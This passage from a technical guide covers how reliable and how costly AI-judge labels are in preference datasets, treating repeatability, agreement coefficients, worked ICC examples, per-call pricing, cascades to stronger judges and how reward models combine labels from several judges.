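These figures probably understate repeatability in ordinary datasets. Yagubyan chose pairs of similarly good answers, both scoring above 9 out of 10 on average, and shuffled their order between calls, so position bias may have caused some of the flips. The calls also used the default temperature of 1. At temperature 0, the flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The remaining flips probably come from rounding on the provider's servers, which can vary with the other requests processed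 at the same time.

Repeating a call and taking the majority vote works less well on unstable questions, where the developer needs it most. Across all questions, three calls were enough to match the 50-call verdict 90% of the time, and 11 calls were enough for 95%. On the unstable questions, it took 15 calls to reach 90%, and even 50 were not enough for 95%.

Even after 50 calls each, the two judges preferred the same answer on only 22 of the 29 questions, or 76%. Rewording the prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 tests. These samples are small, and the margin of error on the 76% is about 16 points, but the results suggest that repeated calls cannot remove the disagreement caused by the choice of judge and the wording of the prompt.

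### Preference cycles

If a judge compares every pair in a group, the developer can check for preference cycles, one sign of inconsistency, without buying extra labels. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the share of groups with at least one cycle the Cycle Incidence Rate, and uses it to motivate Topological Consensus Rewards, a method that removes cycles before training. In groups of four responses from RewardBench 2, the rate ranged from 5.0% for GPT-5.2 to 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. A judge that tossed a coin for every pair would produce cycles in 62.5% of groups, because 40 of the 64 possible sets of verdicts contain a cycle.

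But many errors leave no cycle. If a judge gets one of the six comparisons wrong, and the two responses are neighbours in the true ranking, the error just swaps them and the result is still a valid ranking. Three of the six pairs are neighbours, and a judge is most likely to get these wrong because their quality is closest. A judge with a consistent bias, such as always preferring the longer response, never produces cycles.

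A judge can also avoid cycles by declaring ties, since a tie doesn't put either response ahead. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tried several prompts with Qwen3-32B. The prompt with the fewest cycles (2.3% of groups) had an accuracy of 76.8%, while the one with the most (6.7%) had 85.7%. They attribute the extra cycles to more decisive prompts, which produce more verdicts that can contradict each other. Some cycles may also reflect real preferences, for instance if one response is the most accurate, another the clearest and a third the most complete. The cycle rate is therefore a rough measure of noise, and it is only comparable between judges with similar tie rates that label groups of the same size.

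### What single labels can show

If judges are assigned to groups at random, one label per group is enough to compare how often each judge declares a tie, picks the longer response or returns an unreadable answer. If the order of the responses is also random, the share of wins for the first response measures position bias.

A large dataset makes these comparisons quite precise. Suppose each judge labels one pair in each of 2,000 groups, and one judge picks the longer response 60% of the time and another 55%. The margin of error on the 5-point difference is about 3 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

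Single labels can also set limits on agreement. If one judge picks the longer response in 80% of pairs and another in 55%, they would disagree on between 25% and 65% of pairs if they labelled the same ones. If both judges picked the longer response 60% of the time, their agreement could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. To measure the actual agreement, the developer needs groups that both judges have labelled.

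### Drawing an overlap sample

An overlap sample is a random subset of groups that two or more judges label. The developer should choose it before seeing any labels. A sample of groups with close scores would underestimate agreement in the dataset, and a sample of easy groups would overestimate it.

Five judges form ten pairs, and the sample should cover every pair. The developer can take 80 groups from each judge's share of a random-judge dataset and send 20 to each of the other four judges. This gives every pair 40 groups in common and takes 400 extra calls if a judge labels a whole group in one call. Within each judge's share, the developer should sample every topic and source in proportion to its number of groups.

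If the judges agree on 75% of the 400 groups, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{400}} \approx 0.042$$

or about 4 points. For a single pair of judges with 40 groups, the margin is about 13 points, which is enough to notice a judge that disagrees with everyone but not to rank the pairs. Having all five judges label all 400 groups would bring the margin for every pair down to about 4 points, but it would take 1,600 extra calls.

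If the developer wants more groups from a small but important topic, they have to weight each topic's agreement by its share of the dataset when calculating the overall figure. Suppose legal questions make up 10% of the dataset and half of the sample, and the judges agree on 60% of legal groups and 80% of the others. The unweighted agreement is 70%, but the correct figure for the dataset is 78%.

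Measuring repeatability requires a separate sample in which the original judge labels each group again. With 40 groups from each judge, or 200 in total, a repeatability of 90% has a margin of error of about 4 points. Calling the judge once more on each group, with the responses in a different order, measures order stability. Norman and colleagues recommend at least three runs with response caching turned off. Otherwise, the provider or the developer's own software may return a stored answer, making the judge appear perfectly repeatable.

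The order of the responses also affects agreement between judges. Two judges that always picked the first response would agree on every pair if they saw the same order, and on half the pairs if the order was shuffled separately for each. If a rerun would reshuffle the responses, the developer should also reshuffle them for the second judge and for the repeated calls when estimating how many labels would stay the same in a rerun. Keeping the order the same isolates the differences between judges, but any position bias they share will still raise their agreement.

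The developer can apply the rerun formula using these two samples. A repeatability of 0.90 and a between-judge agreement of 0.75 give a rerun rate of 0.78, with a margin of about 3.5 points.

Published overlap samples are about this size, but every judge usually labels every item. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had three judges from different providers each score 200 answers per metric. Each judge had written 40 of the answers and other models had written the other 80, so the sample could also be used to test for self-preference. The judges agreed about as poorly on rankings as on scores, which suggests that differences in severity were not the main cause of the disagreement.

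*What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) sampled 250 responses, 50 from each fifth of the score range, and found high agreement among four judges. Sampling evenly across the range ensures that both good and bad responses are included, but it can also make agreement look higher than it is in the full dataset, where scores may be closer together.

### Choosing an agreement coefficient

Raw agreement, the percentage of groups on which two judges give the same label, is easy to understand but can be misleading when one label is common. If two judges each pass 95% of responses at random, they will agree 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

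$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of groups on which the two judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each judge uses each label. In the example both are 0.905, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

When judges compare two responses shown in random order, each judge should pick the first about half the time, so chance agreement is about 50% if there are no ties. An observed agreement of 75% then gives a kappa of 0.50. Kappa also depends on how the developer codes the labels. If the labels are "longer" and "shorter" instead of "first" and "second", and both judges pick the longer response 70% of the time, chance agreement is 58% and kappa falls to 0.40, even though the verdicts are the same.

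The developer should check that raw agreement and kappa cover the same groups before comparing them. Norman and colleagues found that judges matched human verdicts on 79% to 85% of MT-Bench comparisons but had kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement. But with three equally common labels, 85% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.78. The percentages exclude comparisons that people called a tie, and the kappas probably include them, which would explain much of the gap.

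Other coefficients suit other kinds of labels:

| Labels in the overlap sample | Coefficient | What counts as agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts from the same two judges on every group | Cohen's kappa | The same verdict |
| Verdicts from a fixed number of judges per group, drawn from a larger pool | Fleiss' kappa | The same verdict |
| Scores, or any labels when some groups have more of them than others | Krippendorff's alpha | Labels that are close on the chosen scale |
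| Rankings of the same responses by every judge | Kendall's W | The same order |
| Scores, when judge offsets matter | ICC(1,1) or ICC(2,1) | The same scores |
| Scores, when judge offsets cancel | ICC(3,1) | The same differences between scores |

Caban (2026) gives similar advice in *Measurement Without Validity* and warns against using Cohen's kappa for pools whose members change from item to item. Fleiss' kappa uses the same formula but calculates chance agreement from all the judges' labels together. If the pool picks the first response 45% of the time, the second 45% of the time and a tie 10% of the time, chance agreement is $0.45^2 + 0.45^2 + 0.10^2 = 0.415$. An observed agreement of 75% then gives a kappa of 0.57. Fleiss' kappa is the natural choice for the 400-group sample, where two of the five judges label each group.

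Krippendorff's alpha is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between labels of the same item and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between any two labels in the sample. For scores, disagreement is usually the squared difference, so 7 and 8 count as much closer than 2 and 8.

Kendall's W measures how well $m$ judges agree on a ranking of $n$ responses. The developer adds up the ranks that each response received and calculates $S$, the sum of the squared deviations of these totals from their average. Then

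$$W = \frac{12S}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

Identical rankings give a W of 1. Random rankings by $m$ judges give an average of $1/m$, so with two judges a W of 0.5 is no better than chance. In an overlap sample, the developer calculates W for each group and averages the results.

Caban surveyed 55 papers, mostly on evaluating AI agents, and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected coefficient. He proposes a minimum alpha of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for safety ratings and 0.80 for decisions about deployment. These thresholds are for evaluation, and data that falls below them may still be useful for training.

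### A small example worked by hand

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the correlation between two ratings of the same item. Shrout and Fleiss (1979) distinguish three cases in *Intraclass Correlations*. ICC(1,1) applies when each item has its own randomly drawn judges. ICC(2,1) applies when the same judges rate every item and are treated as a sample from a larger population of judges. ICC(3,1) applies when the same judges rate every item and are the only judges of interest. The second number is 1 in each case because the coefficient describes a single judge's rating, not an average.

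Suppose two judges score the same four responses.

| Response | Lenient judge | Harsh judge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Average | 8 | 6 | 7 |

The squared deviations of the eight scores from 7 add up to 20. The calculation splits this total into three parts:

- Differences between responses account for $2(0.5^2 + 0.5^2 + 1.5^2 + 1.5^2) = 10$. Dividing by 3 degrees of freedom gives a mean square of $M_R = 3.33$.
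- Differences between judges account for $4(1^2 + 1^2) = 8$. With 1 degree of freedom, $M_J = 8$.
- The remaining 2 comes from interactions and noise. With 3 degrees of freedom, $M_E = 0.67$.

ICC(1,1) does not separate the last two parts, so it uses their combined mean square, $M_W = (8+2)/4 = 2.5$. With $k = 2$ judges and $n = 4$ responses, the three coefficients are

$$\text{ICC}(1,1) = \frac{M_R - M_W}{M_R + (k-1)M_W} = \frac{0.83}{5.83} \approx 0.14$$

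$$\text{ICC}(2,1) = \frac{M_R - M_E}{M_R + (k-1)M_E + k(M_J - M_E)/n} = \frac{2.67}{7.67} \approx 0.35$$

$$\text{ICC}(3,1) = \frac{M_R - M_E}{M_R + (k-1)M_E} = \frac{2.67}{4.00} \approx 0.67$$

The other measures vary even more. The judges never give the same score, so their raw agreement is 0%, and Krippendorff's alpha is 0.125. Kendall's W, corrected for ties, is 0.94. The judges give the same result for four of the six pairs of responses. On each of the other two, one judge scores the responses equally and the other prefers one. They disagree mostly about how severely to score, which matters only if the developer compares scores across groups.

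Shrout and Fleiss discuss a study in which each judge rates a separate random sample of items, much like a random-judge dataset. If the researcher analyses all the ratings together, differences in the judges' severity add to the error, and ICC(2,1) is appropriate. If the researcher analyses each judge's ratings separately and then combines the results, severity has no effect, and ICC(3,1) is appropriate. Filtering by a fixed score is like analysing all the ratings together, and training on differences within groups is like analysing each judge's ratings separately.

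In the overlap sample, the pair of judges changes from group to group. The developer can still calculate ICC(3,1) by finding the sums of squares and degrees of freedom within each group, then adding up each quantity over all the groups. Some statistical software calls ICC(3,1) "two-way mixed effects, consistency, single rater", according to *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine*.

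Each label in a random-judge dataset comes from one judge, so only the single-rater figure applies. Averages are much more reliable than single ratings. *k-Rater Reliability* (2022) found an ICC of 0.590 for one person's ratings in WordSim, a dataset of word similarities, and the standard formula for averages implies about 0.95 for the mean of 13 people's ratings.

In *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026), reviewers' scores for three systems had an alpha of 0.443, a W of 0.503 and an ICC of 0.888. This ICC is for the reviewers' average score and ignores whether some reviewers score consistently higher than others. Reporting it alone would make agreement look much stronger than reporting alpha alone.

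### Coefficients also depend on the responses

Alpha and the ICCs compare the judges' disagreement with the variation between responses, so they rise when the responses differ more, even if the judges are no better. If the judges' errors have a variance of 1, an ICC is 0.5 when the responses' quality has a variance of 1, and 0.8 when it has a variance of 4. The same judges could therefore appear unreliable on eight samples from one model and reliable on answers from a mix of weak and strong models.

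KR-20 measures how consistently the points on a checklist separate good answers from bad ones. It needs only one judge and no correct labels, so it may appeal to someone whose dataset has one label per response. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), Louis Zhu shows that KR-20 can be almost the same for an AI judge as for a perfect one. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against lists of ten points, and Zhu constructed the answers so that the correct verdicts were known. KR-20 was 0.5223 for Claude's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones.

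Claude was wrong on 4.72% of the verdicts. In simulations with that error rate, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. The error rates for missing and present points were more informative than KR-20, because they showed that Claude was clearly too lenient. It accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present.

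Louis Zhu also argues that rerunning one prompt is not enough to assess a judge, because it measures only the randomness between calls. In an earlier pilot, the judge gave 20 answers the same scores twice, which would produce a perfect coefficient even if the scores were wrong. Zhu proposes testing several wordings of the scoring instructions. Three wordings are probably too few. In simulated studies that used three wordings and a judge that never varied on a fixed prompt, the middle 90% of coefficients ranged from 0.67 to 0.99.

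### What to report

A developer who publishes a dataset with one label per group can report the following, with margins of error calculated by resampling whole groups:

| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| Assignment | The judges' exact versions and prompts, the method of assignment, the number of groups each judge labelled and the number it failed to label |
| Judges' habits | Each judge's rate of ties, of choosing the longer response and of choosing the first response |
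| Repeatability | The number of groups and calls, the temperature, and whether caching was off |
| Order stability | The share of labels that stayed the same in a different order, separately for each judge |
| Between-judge agreement | How the overlap sample was drawn, the number of groups for each pair of judges, the raw agreement, and a chance-corrected coefficient with its exact name |
| Rerun rate | The expected share of unchanged labels with newly drawn judges, and with the saved assignments |
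| Cycles | The share of groups with a cycle, the group size and the tie rate, if the judges compared every pair |
| Accuracy | Agreement with trusted labels for each judge and for the whole dataset, and who supplied those labels |
| Responses | Which models wrote them, and how much their scores vary within a group |

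## Counting cost and deciding when to buy a second label

In an overlap sample, a few hundred groups get a second label. Whether to buy one for the other groups depends on the cost of a label and what else the money could buy.

### The cost formula

Commercial providers charge by the token, a word or part of a word, and set separate prices for the text a judge reads and the text it writes. The total cost of labelling is

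$$C = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{1-f_k}\,(i_k p_k + o_k q_k) + hc$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of successful calls the developer needs from judge $k$, including those for the overlap sample, and $f_k$ is the share of its calls that fail. An average call has $i_k$ input tokens at price $p_k$ and $o_k$ output tokens at price $q_k$. The last term is the cost of $h$ human checks at $c$ each. The formula applies when failed calls cost as much as successful ones and the developer retries until one succeeds.

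For 10,000 groups of four responses, the number of successful calls is:

| Labelling method | Fixed, random or rotating judge | Full panel of five | 10% overlap sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking call per group | 10,000 | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| All six pairs, one order | 60,000 | 300,000 | 6,000 |
| All six pairs, both orders | 120,000 | 600,000 | 12,000 |

A full panel doesn't need the overlap sample, because every group already has five labels.

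To price these calls, suppose the prompt and the judge's instructions take 500 tokens together and each response takes 400, so a ranking call has 2,100 input tokens and a pairwise call has 1,300. Suppose the judge writes 500 tokens for a ranking and 300 for a comparison. The next table uses standard rates from early December 2026, from Anthropic's *Pricing* page and the price lists of OpenAI and Google Cloud. OpenAI lists its cheapest model, GPT-6 Luna, at the same price as Claude Haiku 5.5.

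| Judge or design | Price per million tokens (input / output) | One ranking per group | All pairs, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $5 | $34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 / $3.75 | $35 | $252 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $92 | $672 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $368 | $2,688 |
| Random or rotating, all five models | | $101 | $736 |
| Full panel, all five models | | $504 | $3,679 |

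The full cost of the random design with pairwise labels includes the overlap sample and retries. If 3% of calls fail, getting 132,000 successful calls takes about 136,000 attempts and costs $834. *AlpacaFarm* put human comparisons at $300 per 1,000, so having people check 500 pairs would add $150, for a total of $984. With GPT-6 Luna as a fixed judge, the same human checks would cost more than four times as much as all the AI labels.

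Developers who can wait for the results pay less. Anthropic takes 50% off both input and output tokens for batches of requests that don't need an immediate answer, and OpenAI also has a half-price tier. These discounts suit datasets labelled in advance. They are less useful when a judge scores responses during training, because the training run has to wait for each score.

### How unequal prices change the choice

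A full panel takes five times as many calls as a fixed judge, but how much more it costs depends on which judge it is compared with. In the example, Fable supplies a fifth of the panel's labels but accounts for 73% of its cost. A developer who already planned to use Fable for every group could add the other four judges for 37% more. One who planned to use Luna would pay about 110 times as much for the full panel.

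Dropping Fable from the panel reduces its cost from $3,679 to $991. In a random-judge design, the developer can keep Fable but draw it less often. If Fable labels 5% of the groups and the other four judges split the rest equally, the cost falls from $736 to $370. Each judge still gets a random sample of groups, so comparisons of their labelling tendencies remain fair, though Fable's sample shrinks to about 500 groups.

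Price also affects how to label a group. Comparing all pairs in both orders takes 12 times as many calls as ranking the group once, but costs only about seven times as much here because each call is shorter. With very long responses, pairwise comparison can be cheaper, because Anthropic charges five times as much for Haiku 5.5 when a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. Ranking four responses of 30,000 tokens each in a single call would exceed that limit and cost about 6 cents for input. Comparing each pair once would take six calls, all below the limit, and cost about 3.6 cents.

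Long instructions are cheaper to reuse when the provider caches the text that many calls share. A 3,000-token rubric costs 2.4 cents per call at Fable's standard rate and 0.06 cents when Anthropic reads it from its cache. A pool needs a separate cached copy for each judge, but this adds little to the total cost when each judge handles thousands of calls.

### Why cost per call misleads

The table assumes that every judge uses the same number of tokens, which is unrealistic for models that reason before answering. Providers bill that reasoning as output, even though the label may be a single letter. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* recorded the cost of running several models on the same 5,003 verdicts. GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same list price, $2 for input and $12 for output, but Terra's verdicts cost about $15 and Gemini's about $62.

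A judge with a low list price can also be expensive to run. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had a lower list price than GPT-5.6 Luna but cost more than twice as much, $4.18 against $1.84. It produced nine times as many reasoning tokens on the seven sets of items with graded scales. The researchers reached DeepSeek through OpenRouter, which passes requests to other companies' servers, and the bill was a third higher than an estimate based mostly on DeepSeek's own prices. Raising the reasoning effort of Gemini 3.8 Flash also roughly doubled its cost without adding any calls. A developer should therefore run each judge on a few hundred real groups and use the billed cost, not the list price.

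The cost per usable label is the total bill divided by the number of labels the program can read. If only 62.7% of a judge's answers are readable, as with the worst judge on PRIMEAPE, each usable label costs as much as 1.6 calls. Google Cloud doesn't charge for requests that return an error code, but a malformed answer usually arrives as a successful request, so the developer still pays for it.

The cost per correct label also takes accuracy into account:

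$$\text{cost per correct label} = \frac{\text{cost per usable label}}{\text{accuracy}}$$

The next table applies it to 406 verdicts from *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* on whether chatbot replies met HealthBench's medical criteria. Jev is a "decision model", which returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. The last column treats all 406 verdicts as usable.

| Judge | Total cost | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 correct verdicts |
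|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | $0.013 | 77.1% | $0.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.226 | 70.4% | $0.79 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.430 | 76.4% | $1.39 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $1.560 | 79.6% | $4.83 |

These averages understate the price of higher accuracy. Switching from DeepSeek to Gemini would add about 13 correct verdicts for an extra $1.13, or $87 per 1,000 correct verdicts added. That is still less than the $300 people would charge for 1,000 comparisons.

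Cost per correct label favours bad judges. A coin toss is free and gets half of pairwise labels right, so its cost per correct label is zero. A better measure for two-way choices is the number of labels multiplied by $(2a-1)^2$, where $a$ is accuracy. If correct labels count as +1 and wrong ones as −1, their average is $2a-1$, and the random error in that average shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. Labels that are right 80% of the time are therefore worth four times as much as labels right 65% of the time, and coin tosses are worth nothing.

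By this measure, one Gemini verdict in the table is worth 2.1 Luna verdicts but costs as much as 6.9. Luna is the better buy if the developer has enough groups to label and Luna's errors are random. If the errors come from a consistent preference, extra Luna labels will repeat them.

### The cost of running several providers

With several judges, the slowest one determines when the dataset is finished. On the graded items in the same study, Luna returned about eight verdicts per second with 16 requests running at once, and DeepSeek returned 1.2 per second with 32 requests. If pairwise calls ran at those speeds, Luna would finish its 24,000-call share of a five-judge random design in about 50 minutes, while DeepSeek would need five and a half hours. In a full panel, DeepSeek would make 120,000 calls, which would take more than a day.

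Rate limits can cause delays too. Anthropic sets different limits for different tiers of customers. Perplexity's Decider, another decision model, accepted at most 10 requests per second, so 120,000 calls would take at least 3 hours and 20 minutes. Sending waiting groups to whichever judge is free would break the random assignment, because slow judges would lose groups, perhaps mostly those that take longest to read.

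Each judge also needs its own prompt tests. Testing one prompt version on 200 groups takes 2,400 pairwise calls with a fixed judge and 12,000 with a pool of five. The calls cost about $74 at the pool's average price, but someone has to read the failures and fix the prompt or the parser for each model.

Using more judges also raises the chance that one will change or disappear. If each model version has a 10% chance of being withdrawn during a project, there is a 41% chance of losing at least one of five. Losing one of five random judges affects only a fifth of the dataset, whereas losing a fixed judge stops the whole project. Most requests in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* used model names without a fixed version, so the same requests could return different verdicts later.

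Prices can also change during a project. Google will double the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash and its discounted batch rate for input on 1 January 2027. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80% in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). Switching to a cheaper judge halfway through would change the labelling standard, so the saving should be large enough to justify a new batch.

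### Label more groups once, or fewer groups several times?

This question came up long before AI judges, when companies paid crowd workers to label images. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) summarises two earlier answers. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) showed that the value of repeated labelling depends on the cost of a new example relative to a label. Ipeirotis and colleagues (2014) found that repeated labels help only when the workers' accuracy is below a threshold.

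In AI feedback, a new example is a new response group, and its cost includes writing the responses. If a group costs $g$ to produce and $c$ to label once, a budget $B$ pays for

$$N = \frac{B}{g + rc}$$

groups with $r$ labels each. If the responses already exist, $g$ is zero and three labels per group leave the developer with a third as many groups. If producing a group costs ten times as much as labelling it, which is plausible when the responses are long agent runs, three labels still leave 85% as many.

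Khetan and colleagues assume that new examples are free and derive an upper bound on a trained classifier's extra error. For a given total number of labels, the bound is proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{r}}{1-2\beta_r}$$

where $\beta_r$ is the average probability that their method gives to the wrong answer after seeing $r$ labels. The square root reflects the smaller number of examples. With one label per example, $\beta_1$ is $2a(1-a)$ for workers of accuracy $a$. More labels reduce $\beta_r$ but increase $\sqrt{r}$. The formula gives these values, where lower is better:

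| Workers' accuracy | One label | Three labels | Five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6.25 | 4.67 | 4.34 |
| 82.5% | 2.37 | 2.38 | 2.59 |
| 90% | 1.56 | 1.93 | 2.31 |

The lines cross at 82.5%, and Khetan and colleagues conclude that labelling each example once is best above that accuracy. In their experiments, single labels were also best at much lower accuracies. Many AI judges fall below 82.5% on preference data, but that alone is not a reason to use a panel, because the bound gives a guaranteed maximum error and the error a developer should expect can be lower.

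In one of these experiments, 100 simulated workers labelled images in ten categories. Each worker had a 20% chance of being always right and an 80% chance of always guessing. Khetan and colleagues trained a model on the labels, estimated each worker's accuracy by comparing the labels with the model's predictions, and then retrained the model with the labels weighted by those estimates. For a fixed total number of labels, this method had the lowest error with one label per image. An ordinary Dawid–Skene approach, which cannot identify the guessers from single labels, had lower error with five labels per image than with one. Khetan and colleagues' method also did best with single labels on real crowd labels for MS-COCO, a set of photographs.

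Each worker has to label many examples for this to work, which is also true of judges in a large random-judge dataset. The theory also assumes that workers make independent errors and that each worker is equally accurate on every example. AI judges violate both assumptions, and this method, like Dawid–Skene, can give more weight to judges that share the pool's biases.

Shared errors also make a second label less valuable. In Kohli's MNLI test, nine votes raised accuracy only from 67.5% to 72.0%. If new groups are free, one call on each of 90,000 groups is worth 5.7 times as much, by the $(2a-1)^2$ measure, as nine calls on each of 10,000 groups. Nine calls per group are better value only when producing a group costs more than about 13 times as much as labelling it once. This is a rough guide, since a model trained on more groups also sees more varied prompts.

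A developer can also run out of prompts. If only 500 suitable questions exist in a rare language and more responses to them would add little, the developer has to spend any remaining money on better labels.

### Repeat Ranking

Devine (2024), in *Are You Sure?*, tested a different use of repeated labels, deciding which groups to discard. Seven models answered prompts in 62 languages, and GPT-4 ranked each group of seven responses five times, with the responses in a new random order each time. Removing failed calls left 2,714 groups. GPT-4 was often inconsistent even at temperature 0. Only 8.4% of top-ranked responses came first in all five rankings, and 20.2% of bottom-ranked responses came last in all five.

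Devine used Kendall's W to measure the agreement between each group's five rankings and kept the groups with the highest values. Devine labelled the response with the best combined rank as preferred and the one with the worst as rejected, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on different shares of the data and tested it on MT-Bench in six languages, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

| Training data | Groups | Average MT-Bench score |
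|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 7.42 |
| All groups | 2,714 | 7.71 |
| Most consistent 75% | 2,018 | 7.78 |
| Most consistent 50% | 1,350 | 7.91 |
| Most consistent 25% | 674 | 7.84 |
| Random half | about 1,350 | 7.47 |

The most consistent half beat the full dataset in four languages, tied in English and lost in French. It beat the random half in all six, so the filter did more than reduce the amount of data. But the gain over the full dataset was only 0.2 points, and the judge came from the same model family as the model that made the labels.

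Results were erratic on Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test that needs no AI judge. The starting model scored 66.4%. The model trained on all the groups scored 53.5%, compared with 66.2% for the model trained on 75% of them, 60.2% for 50%, and 66.9% for 25%. If label consistency were the main factor, the score should not have dropped when the share of groups was cut from 75% to 50%. Variation between training runs may explain part of these differences, including those on MT-Bench.

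The experiment also doesn't show that five labels are better than one. The model trained on all groups used the combined result of all five rankings, so it also had the benefit of repeated labels. The 13,570 rankings could instead have labelled five times as many groups once, but Devine did not test that option. The best model used only 1,350 groups, so the labelling took about ten calls for each group kept.

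Repeat Ranking also favours easy groups, such as those where one answer is in the wrong language, and it keeps any label that GPT-4 consistently gets wrong.

The developer can make repeated labels cheaper by stopping once the result is settled. For a choice between two responses, the developer can ask two judges and call a third only if they disagree. The outcome is the same as a majority vote of three. If two judges agree 72% of the time, this takes an average of 2.28 calls per pair instead of 3.

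### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

In a cascade, a cheap judge labels every case and a stronger judge relabels only those where the cheap judge's confidence is low. If the cheap judge costs $c_1$ per label, the stronger one costs $c_2$, and the stronger one relabels a share $d$ of the cases, the average cost per case is $c_1 + dc_2$. At the earlier prices, having Luna compare every pair and Fable relabel 20% of them would cost $571, compared with $2,688 for Fable alone.

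*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents such a cascade for use during training. The cheap judge is a reward model that compares two responses and also estimates how far the pair is from its training data. Unfamiliar pairs go to a strong language model that reasons before choosing. Familiar pairs stay with the reward model even when the responses are close in quality, because people may also disagree about close pairs and a stronger judge may not help.

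On the hardest part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices small errors regardless of style, a Skywork reward model was right 46.6% of the time, worse than chance, while the stronger judge, DeepSeek-R1, was right 78.9%. For the same number of calls to the stronger judge, sending it the uncertain pairs gave higher accuracy than sending it random ones, and led to better models after training.

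Beating random selection is easier than beating the stronger judge alone. On the cases that the cascade passes on, its labels are the stronger judge's own. Any difference in accuracy between the cascade and the stronger judge therefore comes from the cases that the cheap judge keeps:

$$\text{gain over the stronger judge} = (1-d)(a_1 - a_2)$$

Here $a_1$ is the cheap judge's accuracy on the cases it keeps, and $a_2$ is the accuracy the stronger judge would have on the same cases. The cascade is more accurate than the stronger judge alone only if $a_1 > a_2$.

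That rarely happened in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, which simulated cascades with Jev or the Decider as the cheap judge. The language models repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors on graded scales, when about 50% would be expected if their errors were independent. When the researchers chose the confidence threshold on one half of the data and tested it on the other, cascades starting with Jev did worse than the best single judge on six of nine sets of items. The largest average gain was 1.5 points. Even with thresholds chosen on the test data, cascades from Jev to the cheaper language models gained at most 2.7 points.

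Cascades starting with the Decider gained at most 1.7 points because the Decider was already the best single judge on six of the nine sets, so passing cases to a language model often made the labels worse. No cascade using more expensive language models beat the best single judge, cheap or expensive, by more than 1.7 points.

On seven of the nine sets, a cascade starting with Jev matched the accuracy of the best language model at less than half the cost, and on chemistry answers it cost only 6.6% as much. On learner essays it saved almost nothing, because Jev was as likely to be wrong when confident as when unsure. Before building a cascade, a developer should check on human-labelled groups that the cheap judge's accuracy rises with its confidence. If it does, a cascade can reduce the bill, but a developer who wants higher accuracy should first test the stronger judge on every group.

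A group of four responses has six pairs, so if 20% of pairs are uncertain and they are spread independently, 74% of groups contain at least one uncertain pair. Sending all of those groups to the stronger judge would remove most of the saving. If the labels are pairwise verdicts, the developer can send only the uncertain pairs. Scores need one judge for the whole group, so the developer could send only the groups where the top response is in doubt.

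A cascade also gives the stronger judge an unrepresentative sample. It labels the hardest groups, so it may appear less accurate or less decisive than the cheap judge even when it is better. To compare them fairly, the developer should have both judges label a random sample of all the groups, including those where the cheap judge was confident. That sample is also the only way to find the cheap judge's confident errors, which the cascade never passes on.

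## What a model learns from labels by different judges

Training data normally record which response won but not which judge chose it, so training a model on labels from five judges merges their standards into one. That merged standard depends on the training method and on whether the judges make the same mistakes.

### How a reward model combines the judges

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study "hidden context", which is anything that affects a label but that the reward model doesn't see. The judge's identity is one example. They prove that a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks responses by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory:

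$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

Here $n$ is the number of responses and $p(a,b)$ is the probability that a randomly drawn judge prefers $a$ to $b$, with $p(a,a)$ set to one half. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the model can give each response any reward.

Suppose three of five judges rank three responses A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A.

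| Response | Judges preferring it to A | To B | To C | Average | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% | 0 |

The reward model ranks B first, although three of the five judges prefer A to B. B gains because all five judges prefer it to C. If the group contained only A and B, A would get the higher reward. Adding a weak response to a group can therefore change the order of the other two.

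In a random-judge dataset, each group has only one judge's ranking, so training merges the judges' rankings across groups. If many prompts offer the same kind of choice, about 60% of their labels follow the first ranking and 40% the second. The Borda result then holds to the extent that the reward model treats those prompts as alike.

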